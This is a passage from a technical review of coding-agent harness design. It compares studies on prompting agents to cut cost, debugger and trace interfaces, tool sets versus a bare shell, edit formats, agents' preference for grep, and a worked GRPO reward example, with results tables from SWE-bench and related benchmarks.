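| mini-SWE-agent, Sonnet 4.6 | Verified | −41.73%* | +0.50 | −39% | −66% |
| mini-SWE-agent, MiniMax-M3 | Verified | −16.03%* | −2.17 | −30% | −12% |
| mini-SWE-agent, Qwen-3.5 Plus | Verified | −11.34%* | +2.67 | −7% | 0% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | Pro | −1.51% | −2.33 | +46% | −89% |
| mini-SWE-agent, Sonnet 4.6 | Pro | −33.00%* | 0.00 | −23% | −38% |
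| mini-SWE-agent, MiniMax-M3 | Pro | −7.88%* | +2.00 | −5% | 0% |
| mini-SWE-agent, Qwen-3.5 Plus | Pro | +3.57% | +1.00 | +4% | −4% |

Cost fell robustly in six of the eight settings, by 7.88% to 41.73%. The only robust change in resolve rate was a drop of 1.5 points, or three tasks in 200, for Claude Code on Verified. Claude Code's costs had less room to fall because its built-in instructions already discourage some of the waste.

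The instructions saved the most with Sonnet 4.6, cutting mini-SWE-agent's costs on Verified by 42%. That is about twice the 21% of spending that had gone to repeated tests, near-copied scripts and repeated reading, the waste the instructions targeted. Hu and colleagues explain that each avoided action also shortens the history that the harness resends on later calls, and may prevent further work that the action would have led to.

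The instructions may also make agents stop sooner or do less work overall. Qwen-3.5 Plus cost 11% less on Verified, although it repeated tests and scripts almost as often as before. The study tested all seven instructions together, so it can't show which ones mattered. But a simple request to stop may not be enough. When Yang and colleagues told Qwen3.6-27B to submit as soon as the relevant tests passed, its costs fell by only 8.4%.

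Hu and colleagues also had each model write rules for itself from its earlier runs. Each list had 23 to 41 rules, many of them about specific problems such as shell quoting. The rules cut costs robustly in three settings, by 8.86% to 22.32%. When the expense of writing the rules was spread over the 300 test tasks, only one robust saving remained.

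## Inspecting a program while it runs

A test run shows a program's result but not the steps that led to it. If a function stores a wrong value and nothing crashes, the only symptom may be a wrong number printed much later, and any of dozens of functions could have caused it. Agents usually look for the source by adding print statements and running the program again. A debugger instead pauses the program partway through so the agent can read the variables at that point.

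### Breakpoints, steps and frames

A breakpoint marks a line where the program should pause. Python's built-in debugger, pdb, then accepts short commands. `p x` prints the variable `x`, `next` runs one line, `step` enters a function that the line calls, and `continue` runs the program until the next breakpoint.

Each function call has a frame, which holds its arguments, its local variables and the place to return to. The frames form the call stack. A call adds a frame to the top, and a return removes it. If a script calls `register("joe")` in the ten-line username program and the program pauses inside `is_valid`, the stack has frames for the script, `register` and `is_valid`. The debugger can read the variables in all three. Once `is_valid` returns, its frame is gone, and a pdb user who wants to see what happened inside the call has to run the program again with an earlier breakpoint.

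### One wrong matrix, three ways

Astropy, a Python library for astronomy, has a function called `separability_matrix` that computes which inputs of a mathematical model affect which outputs. In the task astropy-12907, the model contains a nested pair of straight-line functions. Each line depends only on its own input, so the corner of the matrix that describes them should have the rows `[1, 0]` and `[0, 1]`. The program instead fills that corner with ones and raises no error.

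*Empowering Autonomous Debugging Agents with Efficient Dynamic Analysis* (Xiang, Xu et al., 2026) uses this bug to compare three ways of debugging. An agent that saw only the final output confirmed the bug, edited the code based on a guess, got the same wrong matrix and guessed again. An agent with pdb set a breakpoint in `_separable`, which does the calculation, and issued 29 debugger commands without clear progress. It then gave up on pdb and started writing a debugging script.

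The third way starts from a list of the function calls that `_separable` made, with the arguments and return value of each. One of them, the second call to `_cstack`, received the correct small matrix in its argument `right` but returned the wrong large one. A trace of that call shows where the values changed:

| Line | Statement, shortened | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 244 | `cright = np.zeros(...)` | Creates `cright`, filled with zeros |
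| 245 | `cright[...] = 1` | Changes the last two rows to `[1, 1]` and `[1, 1]` |
| 247 | `return np.hstack([cleft, cright])` | Returns the wrong matrix |

Line 245 should copy the values from `right` instead of writing ones. A print statement in `_cstack` would also have shown the error, but the agent would have had to know where to put it. With the list of calls, the agent can look for the first call that received correct values and returned a wrong one.

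### The Agent-centric Debugging Interface

Xiang and colleagues built these traces into a tool called the Agent-centric Debugging Interface. Each trace covers one function call from start to finish. It contains the arguments, the return value, the caller and every statement that ran, along with the variables that each statement changed and any function it called. The agent moves between calls with eight commands:

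- `break` and `clear` set and remove breakpoints on functions. A breakpoint can have a condition, such as `left.shape == (2, 2)`.
- `continue` and `prev` go to the next or previous call that matches a breakpoint.
- `step-into` goes to a chosen call, and `step-out` returns to its caller.
- `call-tree` lists the calls made below the current one, to a depth of three levels.
- `execute` runs an extra statement at a chosen line of a chosen call.

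In django-11119, for example, Django's template engine ignored a setting that controls whether it escapes HTML. The agent used `execute` to print two copies of the setting during the eighth call to `Template.render`. One was `True` and the other `False`, which revealed the fault.

Recording every statement in a large program would be slow, so the tool first records only the order of function calls. When the agent selects a call, the tool runs the program again and records only the statements in that call. This also lets the agent step backwards with `prev`, which pdb can't do. The tool ran the program about five times per task, which took roughly four seconds in total.

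Rerunning the program works only if it behaves the same way each time, so the method is less suited to bugs that depend on timing. For long loops, the trace shows only the first and last iterations. If the error occurs in between, the agent has to find the right iteration with `execute`.

### Results with function-level traces

Xiang and colleagues added either pdb or the new interface to a basic agent that already had a shell. The table shows resolve rates on SWE-bench Verified, with the average cost per task in brackets.

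| Model | No debugger | With pdb | With the new interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 55.0% ($1.02) | 55.8% ($1.62) | 63.8% ($1.28) |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 44.4% ($0.49) | 45.0% ($0.89) | 51.2% ($0.58) |
| GPT-4o | 32.6% ($0.87) | 31.2% ($1.09) | 36.2% ($0.93) |
| Qwen3-32B | 29.2% | 28.4% | 31.4% |

Sonnet 3.7 solved 62 tasks only with the new interface and 18 only without it. The 95% interval for the net gain is about 5 to 12 percentage points, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. The gains for GPT-4o and Qwen3 are small enough to be due to chance. Qwen3 also used the interface on only 28% of tasks, compared with 71% for Sonnet 3.7. The cost per solved task with Sonnet 3.7 was $1.85 without a debugger, $2.01 with the new interface and $2.90 with pdb.

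pdb uses extra tokens because it works in small steps. Each command requires a full model call, often to learn one value or move one line. In a conversation that is already 20,000 tokens long, 29 commands resend 580,000 tokens. Sonnet 3.7 tried pdb on 191 tasks, issuing `next` an average of 10.1 times per task, and abandoned the attempt in 53% of them. With the new interface, one command can return the whole history of a function call. The agent used an average of 6.4 commands on the 62 additional tasks it solved with this interface.

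The list of calls that was so useful in the astropy example probably contributed little overall, since Sonnet 3.7 used `call-tree` on only 16 tasks. An experiment on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite suggests that the statement-by-statement record was the most useful part. The basic agent solved 130 tasks. Adding this record raised the total to 142, then adding the arguments raised it to 145, and adding the return value raised it to 152. The last two increases are too small to show that the arguments or the return value helped, and adding the parts in a different order might have changed how much each seemed to contribute.

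The interface also improved the scores of two existing agents on SWE-bench Verified:

| Agent and model | Resolved without it | Resolved with it | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 264 | 292 | $1.43 → $1.57 |
| mini-SWE-agent, GPT-4o | 108 | 128 | $0.98 → $1.16 |
| AutoCodeRover, Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 231 | 248 | $0.74 → $0.86 |
| AutoCodeRover, GPT-4o | 192 | 204 | $0.65 → $0.72 |

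These gains of 2.4 to 5.6 percentage points are weaker evidence. The scores without the interface seem to come from earlier publications and the public leaderboard, not from new runs. The modified agents also had new instructions, and mini-SWE-agent had an added stage for analysing the running program.

### pdb after five failed edits

In an earlier trial, pdb seemed far more useful. Yuan, Moss and colleagues (2025) tested three agents on SWE-bench Lite in *debug-gym*. The first could view files, edit them and run the tests. The second also had pdb from the start, and the third got pdb only after its fifth edit. Each agent had at most 50 steps and 10 edits per task, and the figures are averages of three runs.

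| Model | No pdb | pdb from the start | pdb after five edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37.2% | 48.4% | 52.1% |
| o1-preview | 10.7% | 30.2% | 30.8% |
| o3-mini | 8.5% | 22.1% | 19.8% |
| GPT-4o | 19.1% | 17.2% | 23.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2.4% | 4.0% | 4.8% |

Yuan and colleagues initially withheld the Python debugger pdb because the agent's first few edits often succeeded without it, while later ones rarely did. The delay helped most models, but o3-mini did better with pdb from the start.

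The large gains probably come from the first agent's limits. It had no shell, so it could inspect a variable only by using one of its ten edits to add a print statement. The other two agents could also use pdb to run any line of Python. Their prompts included an instruction to gather information before editing, which may have kept them from using up their edits on guesses. In Xiang and colleagues' trial, the basic agent had a shell, and pdb added less than one point with the same Claude model. The debug-gym scores aren't comparable with ordinary SWE-bench results, because the agents could read and run the benchmark's tests.

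### Keeping track of the debugger's state

A debugger command can be valid at one moment and invalid the next. After a crash, for example, pdb can still show the variables, but the program can't continue to a new breakpoint. *InspectCoder* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that models often lost track of such changes and got stuck in repeated errors.

InspectWare is a layer of software between the model and pdb, the Python debugger. It tracks whether the program is starting, paused, in error, crashed or finished, and it blocks commands that aren't valid in that state. It also gives the model the current line, the call stack and the active breakpoints. One agent uses the debugger to find the cause of a bug, and a second writes the patch.

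The first agent can also test a repair inside the paused program. In one case, a program failed to convert a list of numbers because the list was nested inside another list. The agent flattened the list at the breakpoint and let the program continue. The error disappeared, so the agent proposed that change as the repair.

The main test used 607 faulty programs that Qwen2.5-Max had written for BigCodeBench, a set of short programming problems:

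| Method | Programs repaired |
|---|---|
| InspectCoder | 67.9% |
| Logging variable values automatically (the best rival method) | 64.6% |
| InspectCoder, with a model guessing the debugger's output | 58.9% |
| Explaining the code line by line, without running a debugger | 57.0% |
| InspectCoder without InspectWare | 25.7% |

According to the table, direct access to pdb was much worse than no debugger. But the paper's text gives the benefit of InspectWare as 5.4 points, while the table implies 42, so the true size of the benefit is unclear. InspectCoder's lead over automatic logging was only 3.3 points. On 151 harder competition problems, InspectCoder repaired 19 programs and logging repaired 12. All of these programs were short, and the agents didn't have to search a repository for the fault.

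### Debuggers with newer models

The trials above used models from 2025 or earlier. Experiments with newer models have tested ordinary debuggers, so it is unknown whether function-level traces would still help.

Magnuson, Kitanidis and Lee (2026), in *Pdb or Not to Be*, ran two open models three times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The agents could run the failing tests. These are the average resolve rates:

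| Tools | Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Shell | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| pdb instead of a shell | 49.6% | 40.3% |
| Shell and pdb | 58.1% | 57.9% |

Replacing the shell with pdb clearly hurt, while adding pdb to the shell made little difference, as in Xiang and colleagues' trial. Even a weaker tool could be worth having if it solved different tasks. To check this, Magnuson and colleagues calculated how often at least one of two runs would succeed. If the shell agent solves a task in $c$ of three runs and the pdb agent in $d$ of three, the estimate for one run of each is

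$$1-\frac{(3-c)(3-d)}{9}$$

The average over all tasks was 60.3% for Nemotron and 60.0% for GPT-OSS. Two runs of the shell agent did better, at 62.7% and 64.7%. So when only the pdb agent seemed to solve a task in a single comparison, the difference was mostly due to chance.

The results were different in a preliminary run, where Nemotron resolved 57.0% with pdb and 55.6% with a shell. Magnuson and colleagues attribute much of the difference from the later runs to chance. But the pdb agent's later runs averaged 49.6% with a standard deviation of only 1.4 points, so a change in the setup probably contributed too.

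Debuggers did much better in *Debug2Fix* (Garg and Huang, 2026), where a subagent operated the debugger and answered the main agent's questions. The strictest version also blocked file editing until the main agent had consulted the subagent. The table shows the share of 186 Java bugs that each version fixed.

| Version | GPT-5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No debugger | 60.2% | 71.0% | 75.7% |
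| Debugger tools in the main agent | 60.8% | 70.4% | 64.5% |
| Debugging subagent | 64.0% | 76.1% | 78.0% |
| Subagent, with editing locked at first | 73.1% | 82.3% | 85.5% |

The gains in the last row are large, but they may not all come from the debugger. The lock also forced the agent to investigate before editing, and no version made it investigate in another way, such as by running the failing test. Total tokens rose by about 13% for Sonnet but nearly tripled for GPT-5.

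Sonnet solved fewer tasks with direct access to the tools, even though it used them on only 17 tasks and solved 14 of those, compared with 11 without a debugger. The losses must therefore have come from tasks where it didn't use them. The longer list of tools may have distracted the model, or the run may have had an unrelated problem.

Garg and Huang tested the subagent, without the lock, on 400 Python tasks. The resolve rate rose by 5.0 points for GPT-5, 4.2 for Haiku and 0.8 for Sonnet. In preliminary runs by Magnuson and colleagues, a debugging subagent scored 3 to 5 points below the shell agent. Each of these versions ran only once.

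Garg and Huang examined 50 failures by GPT-5 on the Java bugs, all from the version with the lock. In 18 of them, the debugger couldn't start, usually because the project or test failed to build. In another 17, the subagent's diagnosis was correct, but the main agent wrote a wrong or incomplete fix.

On short programs, the newest models hardly need a debugger. In *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?*, Daxerer, Glock and colleagues (2026) planted 610 one-line faults in solutions to programming puzzles and also rewrote the programs to disguise them. OpenAI's Sol 6.1 and Luna 6 and the open model Qwen 3.8 had to name the faulty line. They found 96.7–99.9% of the faults in the rewritten programs from the code and the problem description alone.

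When the agents could choose their tools, they used the debugger in at most 6.2% of runs on these programs. Sol and Qwen usually ran a short script instead, and Luna mostly used no tool. Optional tools raised Luna's accuracy by 1.5 points and increased its token use from about 2,000 to 3,300 per fault. Telling Luna to gather evidence with the tools raised accuracy by 2.1 points but used 55,000 tokens. Even in the hardest group, half of the original puzzle solutions had fewer than about 20 lines, so these results are weak evidence about faults like the one in astropy, where a wrong value passes through several functions in a large library.

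## The same capability behind different interfaces

The debugger pdb and the function-level traces of the previous section give an agent access to the same variables, but only the traces clearly raised the resolve rate. The two differ in their interface, which is what the model must write to request an action and what text it gets back. New tools often change capability and interface together. For example, an embedding search supplies new information but also lets the model ask in plain language, and either could explain a gain.

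### One edit, three ways

The fix for the Django username bug replaces `$` with `\Z` on two lines of `validators.py`. With only a shell, the model can write:

```
sed -i 's/+\$/+\\Z/' django/contrib/auth/validators.py
```

With a dedicated edit tool, it supplies the path, the old text and the new text:

```
edit_file(path="django/contrib/auth/validators.py",
          old_text="]+$", new_text="]+\\Z", replace_all=true)
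```

If every action is a block of Python, it writes:

```python
from pathlib import Path
file = Path("django/contrib/auth/validators.py")
code = file.read_text()
print(code.count("]+$"))
file.write_text(code.replace("]+$", "]+\\Z"))
```

| | Shell command | Edit tool | Python block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical reply after a successful edit | Nothing | A short confirmation | `2`, the number of matches |
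| Typical reply if the old text isn't found | Nothing | An error message | `0` |
| Can the same request also run the tests? | Yes | No | Yes |

In `sed`, an unescaped `$` means the end of a line. If the model omits the backslash before it, the command matches nothing and leaves the file unchanged. It also prints nothing, just as it does after a successful edit. The edit tool avoids this problem, but many such tools would return an error here without `replace_all`, because the old text occurs twice.

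Quotation marks cause similar trouble in a shell. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026), a study of agents that operate phones, describes a run in which the agent spent ten steps recovering from an error caused by one apostrophe in a note. The same model wrote the note in one call when it had a dedicated tool for writing files.

### SWE-agent's special commands

Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) argued in *SWE-agent* that language models need commands designed for them, just as human programmers need code editors. Their agent had a shell and three kinds of special command:

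- **Search** returns at most 50 matches. If there are more, it returns none and suggests a narrower query.
- **The file viewer** shows 100 numbered lines at a time and states how many lines come before and after them.
- **The edit command** replaces a range of lines, such as 404 to 407, and then shows the new text. If a linter finds a serious error, the harness discards the edit and shows the model what went wrong.

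GPT-4 Turbo was run on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite with one part of the interface changed at a time. The task counts are calculated from the percentages.

| Version | Resolve rate | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Full SWE-agent | 18.0% | 54 |
| No edit command | 10.3% | 31 |
| Edit command without the linter | 15.0% | 45 |
| No search commands | 15.7% | 47 |
| Search that shows one match at a time | 12.0% | 36 |
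| Viewer that shows 30 lines | 14.3% | 43 |
| Viewer that shows the whole file | 12.7% | 38 |

Without the edit command, the model had to rewrite whole files or use `sed`. One search command showed matches one at a time, imitating the "find next" button in a human's editor. The agent did worse with it than with no search command, because it tended to step through every match until it ran out of money or context.

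If a fifth of the tasks changed outcome between versions, as in Khoeurn and colleagues' database agent, a difference of less than about 5 points could be due to chance. The losses from removing the edit command and from showing matches one at a time are larger than that, and the loss from showing whole files is barely larger. The evidence for the linter and the search commands is weaker.

The paper's headline gain of 10.7 points over a shell-only agent is also somewhat inflated, because only SWE-agent's prompt included a worked example. With an example in both prompts, the gap was 7.0 points.

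### Which models can manage with a shell

mini-SWE-agent dropped all of these commands. According to PyPI, its developers now recommend it over SWE-agent except for experiments with tools. But models improved enormously between the two agents, so mini-SWE-agent's high scores don't show whether special commands still help. That requires running one model with both interfaces.

*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of a harness with four models. One version had a shell and seven tools for reading, writing, editing, listing and searching files and fetching web pages. The other had only the shell for these operations. Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 tasks that an agent carries out in a terminal. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

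| Model | SWE-bench Verified, tools → shell only | Cost per task | Terminal-Bench, tools → shell only | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% → 10.2%* | $0.09 → $0.03 | 13.5% → 3.4%* | $0.14 → $0.02 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% → 42.4% | $0.34 → $0.35 | 28.1% → 23.6% | $0.28 → $0.41 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% → 69.4%* | $2.33 → $1.11 | 44.9% → 50.6% | $2.43 → $1.70 |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 68.6% → 45.4%* | $3.14 → $1.72 | 37.1% → 43.8% | $2.22 → $2.75 |

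The smallest Nemotron model needed the tools, but the largest did better without them, at about half the cost on SWE-bench. The smallest model often called tools that were no longer available, and 66% of its shell-only runs on Terminal-Bench ended after such a call. A harness that let the model try again might have reduced the drop in its performance.

Mistral doesn't fit a simple division into weak and strong models. Of the four models, it had the best SWE-bench score with tools, but it lost 23 points without them, and 33% of its shell-only runs ended before it had edited any file. On Terminal-Bench, it used the shell for 72% of its actions when it also had the other tools, and removing them did no measurable harm. Skill with a shell seems to depend on the kind of task as well as the model. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) also found that the effect of changing the harness can reverse from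 one model to another.

The file tools also ran a linter after Python edits and blocked edits to files the model hadn't read. The shell-only version did neither, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the interface.

### Code as the form of every action

In most harnesses, the model makes one tool call at a time, usually written in JSON, a text format for structured data. *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposed CodeAct, in which every action is Python code. The tools become functions, so the model can store a result in a variable, pass it to another tool, or loop over twenty files in one action.

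"Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents" compared Python, JSON and plain text as formats for writing tool calls, using 17 models. When a task needed only one tool call, most models did about as well or better with Python. Python's advantage was clearer on 82 tasks that required several tools, such as planning a trip, where it gave the highest success rate for 12 of the 17 models. GPT-4 Turbo solved 74.4% of these tasks with Python, 53.7% with text and 52.4% with JSON, and took about two fewer turns with Python.

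Each attempt had a limit of ten turns, so part of the higher success rate may come from fitting more work into each turn. None of these tasks involved repairing a codebase.

### Six interfaces and 11,700 runs

Xu and colleagues tested interfaces on code repair while keeping the agent's capabilities nearly constant. Three models attempted 65 SWE-bench Live tasks ten times with each of six interfaces:

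- **Shell only** is the baseline.
- **Simple tools** adds commands for searching, viewing part of a file, replacing text and creating a file.
- **Natural-language search** adds a tool that accepts a question. A subagent running the same model answers it using `grep` and similar commands, so there is no index.
- **Python only** replaces the shell with blocks of Python. Of 100 such blocks that the researchers inspected, 97 did something the shell agents could also do.
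- **Hypothesis list** adds a tool for recording possible causes and how likely each one is.
- **Scratchpad** adds a tool for writing free-form notes.

Resolve rates were broadly similar across the interfaces for each model. The clearest differences were in consistency, exploration and cost. This table shows pass^9, the estimated chance that nine attempts at a task all succeed:

| Interface | Qwen3Coder-30B | Kimi K2.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
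|---|---|---|---|
| Shell only | 0.020 | 0.266 | 0.252 |
| Simple tools | 0.094 | 0.280 | 0.283 |
| Natural-language search | 0.032 | 0.235 | 0.295 |
| Python only | 0.002 | 0.249 | 0.252 |
| Hypothesis list | 0.031 | 0.265 | 0.271 |
| Scratchpad | 0.017 | 0.249 | 0.249 |

Simple tools multiplied Qwen's score by 4.7, but from a very low base. A task solved in all ten runs counts as 1, and a task solved in nine counts as 0.1. Over 65 tasks, Qwen's total rose from 1.3 to 6.1, equivalent to about five more tasks solved in all ten runs. The same calculation gives a gain of about one task for Kimi and two for Sonnet.

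Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison with 30 runs per task and found gains similar to the original ones (0.060 for Qwen and 0.016 for Kimi). Run-to-run noise is therefore unlikely to explain the gains, although the repeat used the same tasks. On other tasks, the chance of five successes in five attempts (pass^5) rose by 8 to 16 points for Qwen and by 0 to 4 for Kimi. Pass^5 also rises with the average resolve rate, so small differences in that rate may explain some of these gains.

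The simple tools seem to have helped Qwen by preventing badly formed commands and edits that broke the program. With the shell alone, it made 0.96 such commands and 1.64 such edits per run. With the simple tools, these fell to 0.01 and 0.19. Errors such as naming a file that doesn't exist rose from 0.52 to 0.97, perhaps because the tools check their inputs and report mistakes that a shell command can leave unreported. Kimi and Sonnet made fewer than one error of any kind per run with the shell, so they had little to gain.

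### Asking for code in plain language

Compared with the shell, natural-language search led all three models to read a wider range of files. Recall of relevant files rose by about 11% for Qwen and Sonnet (from 0.578 to 0.643 for Sonnet) and about 10% for Kimi. Precision fell, from 0.919 to 0.816 for Sonnet. The final patches were hardly more varied, and the resolve rate didn't clearly improve.

A file counted as relevant if agents read it in at least three successful runs with each interface. The researchers checked this rule against human judgments of 619 file reads. Of the reads it marked as relevant, 94.4% were helpful. But because 92.9% of all the reads were helpful, marking every file as relevant would have done nearly as well, so the recall figures are only a rough guide.

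The widening was smaller on SWE-bench Pro tasks (2.7% for Qwen and 0.6% for Kimi). It was also smaller on issues that included a stack trace, which already shows the model where to look (7.5% for Qwen and 2.7% for Kimi).

### Fewer, larger steps

Python saved money by reducing the number of steps. Simple tools raised costs by adding steps for the two models that tended to combine several operations in one shell command.

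| | Qwen3Coder-30B | Kimi K2.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps per run, shell → Python | 77 → 46 | 65 → 47 | 80 → 55 |
| Operations per step with the shell | 1.15 | 1.40 | 1.50 |
| Change in input tokens, shell → simple tools | −32% | +20% | +20% |

Because each call resends the history, fewer calls cost less even if the model reads and writes the same amount. If a run adds $A$ tokens in total, spread evenly over $T$ calls, the input apart from the starting prompt is

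$$\frac{A(T-1)}{2}$$

For Qwen, $A$ was about 31,000 with the shell and 29,000 with Python. The formula gives a 44% drop in tokens, from 1.17 million to 0.65 million. Xu and colleagues report savings of up to 41.6% of steps and 56.3% of tokens. Sonnet also wrote a third less text with Python than in the shell, where it had often rewritten the same file several times before running anything.

The token savings mostly held on other tasks, though Qwen used more tokens with Python on issues with stack traces. With Python, Qwen was also less consistent, and all three models found fewer of the relevant files. Python is a good choice for reducing token use with a capable model, but it is risky with a small model that already performs poorly.

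The hypothesis list and the scratchpad made little difference. The models' scratchpad notes closely resembled the reasoning they wrote without a scratchpad, and in most runs they recorded at most one hypothesis.

### Python against a full set of tools

Xu and colleagues compared Python with a bare shell, but many commercial agents also have a dedicated edit tool. Yang, Yu and Desell (2026), in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, tested Claude Code and Codex with three sets of tools: their usual tools, a shell without the edit tools, and a single tool that runs Python and shell code in a persistent session. They used 100 tasks from SWE-bench and 93 that required a computed result, with three runs of each.

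The table shows the cost of the single tool relative to the cheaper of the other two sets. An asterisk marks a significant difference.

| Agent and model | Computation tasks | SWE-bench tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | −24.6%* | +14.4% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | −6.7% | −19.9%* |

Success rates differed by at most 2.5 points in these comparisons, and none of the differences was significant. On SWE-bench, Claude Code wrote 40% more output with the single tool, partly because it had to write a script for every edit. The extra cost came mainly from tasks that at least one version usually failed, and was only 4.1% on tasks that all three versions usually solved.

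Codex saved money by combining lookups, which reduced tool calls per task from 22.9 to 17.1, and by writing scripts that trimmed their own output. The 99th-percentile length of results fell from about 40,000 characters to 17,000. Giving Codex a shell without the edit tools raised its cost by 4.8%, so the savings didn't come from having fewer tools.

### Line numbers or matching text

SWE-agent's edit command identifies code by line number, and an edit that adds or removes lines renumbers every line below it. Most agents now replace an exact piece of text instead. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of agents' source code, attributes this to developers independently finding that text matching is more reliable. Maddila and colleagues also chose text replacement. They had considered the unified diff, the standard patch format, which puts a header before each change and a plus or minus sign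 before each changed line, but thought it unnatural for models trained largely on ordinary code.

*To Diff or Not to Diff?* (2026) found in experiments that edits in a format resembling a unified diff were much less accurate than edits that simply gave the old and new code.

Text matching can also fail when the search text appears more than once. *Copy-as-Decode* (2026) automatically converted 97 correct edits into several formats, and search-and-replace failed on 11 of them, all for this reason. Unified diffs never failed but needed more tokens. The test favours line numbers because the conversion program always had the correct ones, and a model may not.

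Text replacement can also fail when small differences in spacing keep the agent's text from matching the file. *CODESTRUCT* (2026) gave agents a tool that edits program elements, such as a function's parameters, and checks the syntax first. When GPT-5-mini had to use text replacement instead, its accuracy fell by only 1.4 points, but its cost rose by 38.7%. The paper attributes the extra cost to failed matches and broken edits that the model had to repair.

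Line numbers can still work for a model trained to use them. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes such a model, whose patches include a line number and at least one line to delete. The open-source agent Aider has 13 edit formats and picks one to suit the model.

### What developers have tested

Among the remaining design choices, the size of tool results has the best experimental support. Fan and colleagues varied how much text the model could hold at once. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, replacing old tool results with short placeholders raised Mistral's score on SWE-bench Verified from 12.6% to 64.4%, mainly because runs no longer ended when they hit the limit. With 128,000 tokens, the gain was only 1.2 points. Adding a tool that could restore the old results did not improve performance further on average, and the models rarely used it.

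The harness in *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) also shortened old results under a tight limit and raised the number of tasks solved from 43 to 72 out of 169. But it also intervened when the agent got stuck, which may account for some of the gain.

Results can be too short or too long. Language-server results worked better with a few lines of source code attached, while CodeGraph's long results eliminated its savings. The exact limits in current harnesses are based mostly on practice. For instance, Fan and colleagues cut every result at 24,000 characters but didn't test other values.

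The effect of the number of tools is harder to judge, because these experiments changed which tools the agent had as well as how many. In *Is Bash All You Need?*, 10.8% of shell commands failed on one benchmark when agents had both a shell and dedicated tools, compared with 7.9% when they had only a shell. OPENDEV loads descriptions of external tools only when the agent needs them, to save space in the prompt. Bui presents this as a lesson from building the agent, not as the result of a controlled test.

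There is even less evidence that error messages help. SWE-agent's linter both blocked bad edits and explained what was wrong with them, so we can't tell whether the explanations contributed to its 3-point gain, which may be due to chance. SWE-agent also displays a message when a command succeeds without printing anything. This is a sensible fix for the lack of output from `sed`, but the SWE-agent paper doesn't test it separately.

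The same is true of confirmation after an edit. SWE-agent's edit command displays the changed lines, but the version of SWE-agent without this command also lost the ability to replace several lines in one simple step, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the display. OPENDEV and Fan and colleagues' harness check that the agent has read a file before editing it and that the file hasn't changed since. These checks are also based on practice. A direct test of the display would give two agents the same edit tool, but show one the changed lines and the other only a short confirmation.

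## Why agents ignore tools, and what training changes

Giving an agent a tool often changes little, because the agent may not call it. In Xu's trials, models used the language server for 0–6% of their searches on localization but 45–57% when listing references. Some agents used CodeGraph in addition to their ordinary searches, and stronger models called the debugger more than weaker ones did. Ignoring a tool isn't always a mistake. Opus lost nothing by ignoring the language server on localization, though Haiku might have used fewer tokens with it.

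### Five explanations for the preference for `grep`

Xu proposes five reasons, with the likeliest first:

1. **Training data.** Models have read many examples of people running `grep` and almost none of programs querying a language server.
2. **Ease of use.** A `grep` command is short, while a server query seems to take more effort.
3. **Universality.** `grep` works in any repository without setup.
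4. **Speed.** `grep` answers at once, while a server may still be indexing.
5. **Gaps in the interface.** No single server request finds every use of an idea, including uses in strings and in calls that only running the program would reveal.

Xu tested whether agents ignore the server out of habit or good judgment by comparing agents that could choose freely with agents told to try the server first. If habit were the problem, the instruction should have improved results. It brought no clear improvement, but Opus mostly disobeyed it on localization, so that comparison is weak evidence of what the server could have done. On the reference task, Opus was more accurate when the server was its only search tool than when it could also choose others.

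Xu didn't test the five reasons separately. Setup can't be the immediate obstacle, because the harness had already installed the server. Models might choose the server more often if it had a better interface, such as replies that include source lines. But Xu tested such replies only with an agent that had no text search. Unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain why the same models used the server for half their searches on one task and almost none on another.

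Some indirect evidence suggests that agents ignore tools out of habit. *Small Agents with Semantic Search* reports that models may keep using `grep` even when the prompt describes a semantic search tool called colgrep. To produce training examples, its developers had to prompt a stronger model to use colgrep. They then converted the model's remaining `grep` calls to colgrep where possible and had it redo the others. Xu also favours training models to choose between tools over adding more tools.

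### How rewards change tool use

In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts many tasks and receives a score, called a reward, for each attempt. The training program then adjusts the model to make it more likely to repeat sequences of actions that earned high rewards, so nobody has to write out the correct sequence.

Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO) judges each attempt against other attempts at the same task. If attempt $i$ earns reward $R_i$, and the group's rewards have mean $\bar R$ and standard deviation $s$, its advantage is

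$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\bar R}{s}$$

Suppose an agent tries four times to find the faulty function in django-11620, which is `technical_404_response`. Half of the reward is the F1 score of its answer, and the other half is the share of its tool calls that worked.

| Attempt | Answer | F1 | Working calls | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The right function | 1.0 | 100% | 1.00 | +1.34 |
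| 2 | The right function and two wrong ones | 0.5 | 100% | 0.75 | +0.45 |
| 3 | A wrong function | 0 | 100% | 0.50 | −0.45 |
| 4 | A wrong function | 0 | 50% | 0.25 | −1.34 |

Training raises the probability of what the model wrote in the first two attempts, lowers it for the last two, and limits how much one update can change the model. If all four attempts earned the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the task.

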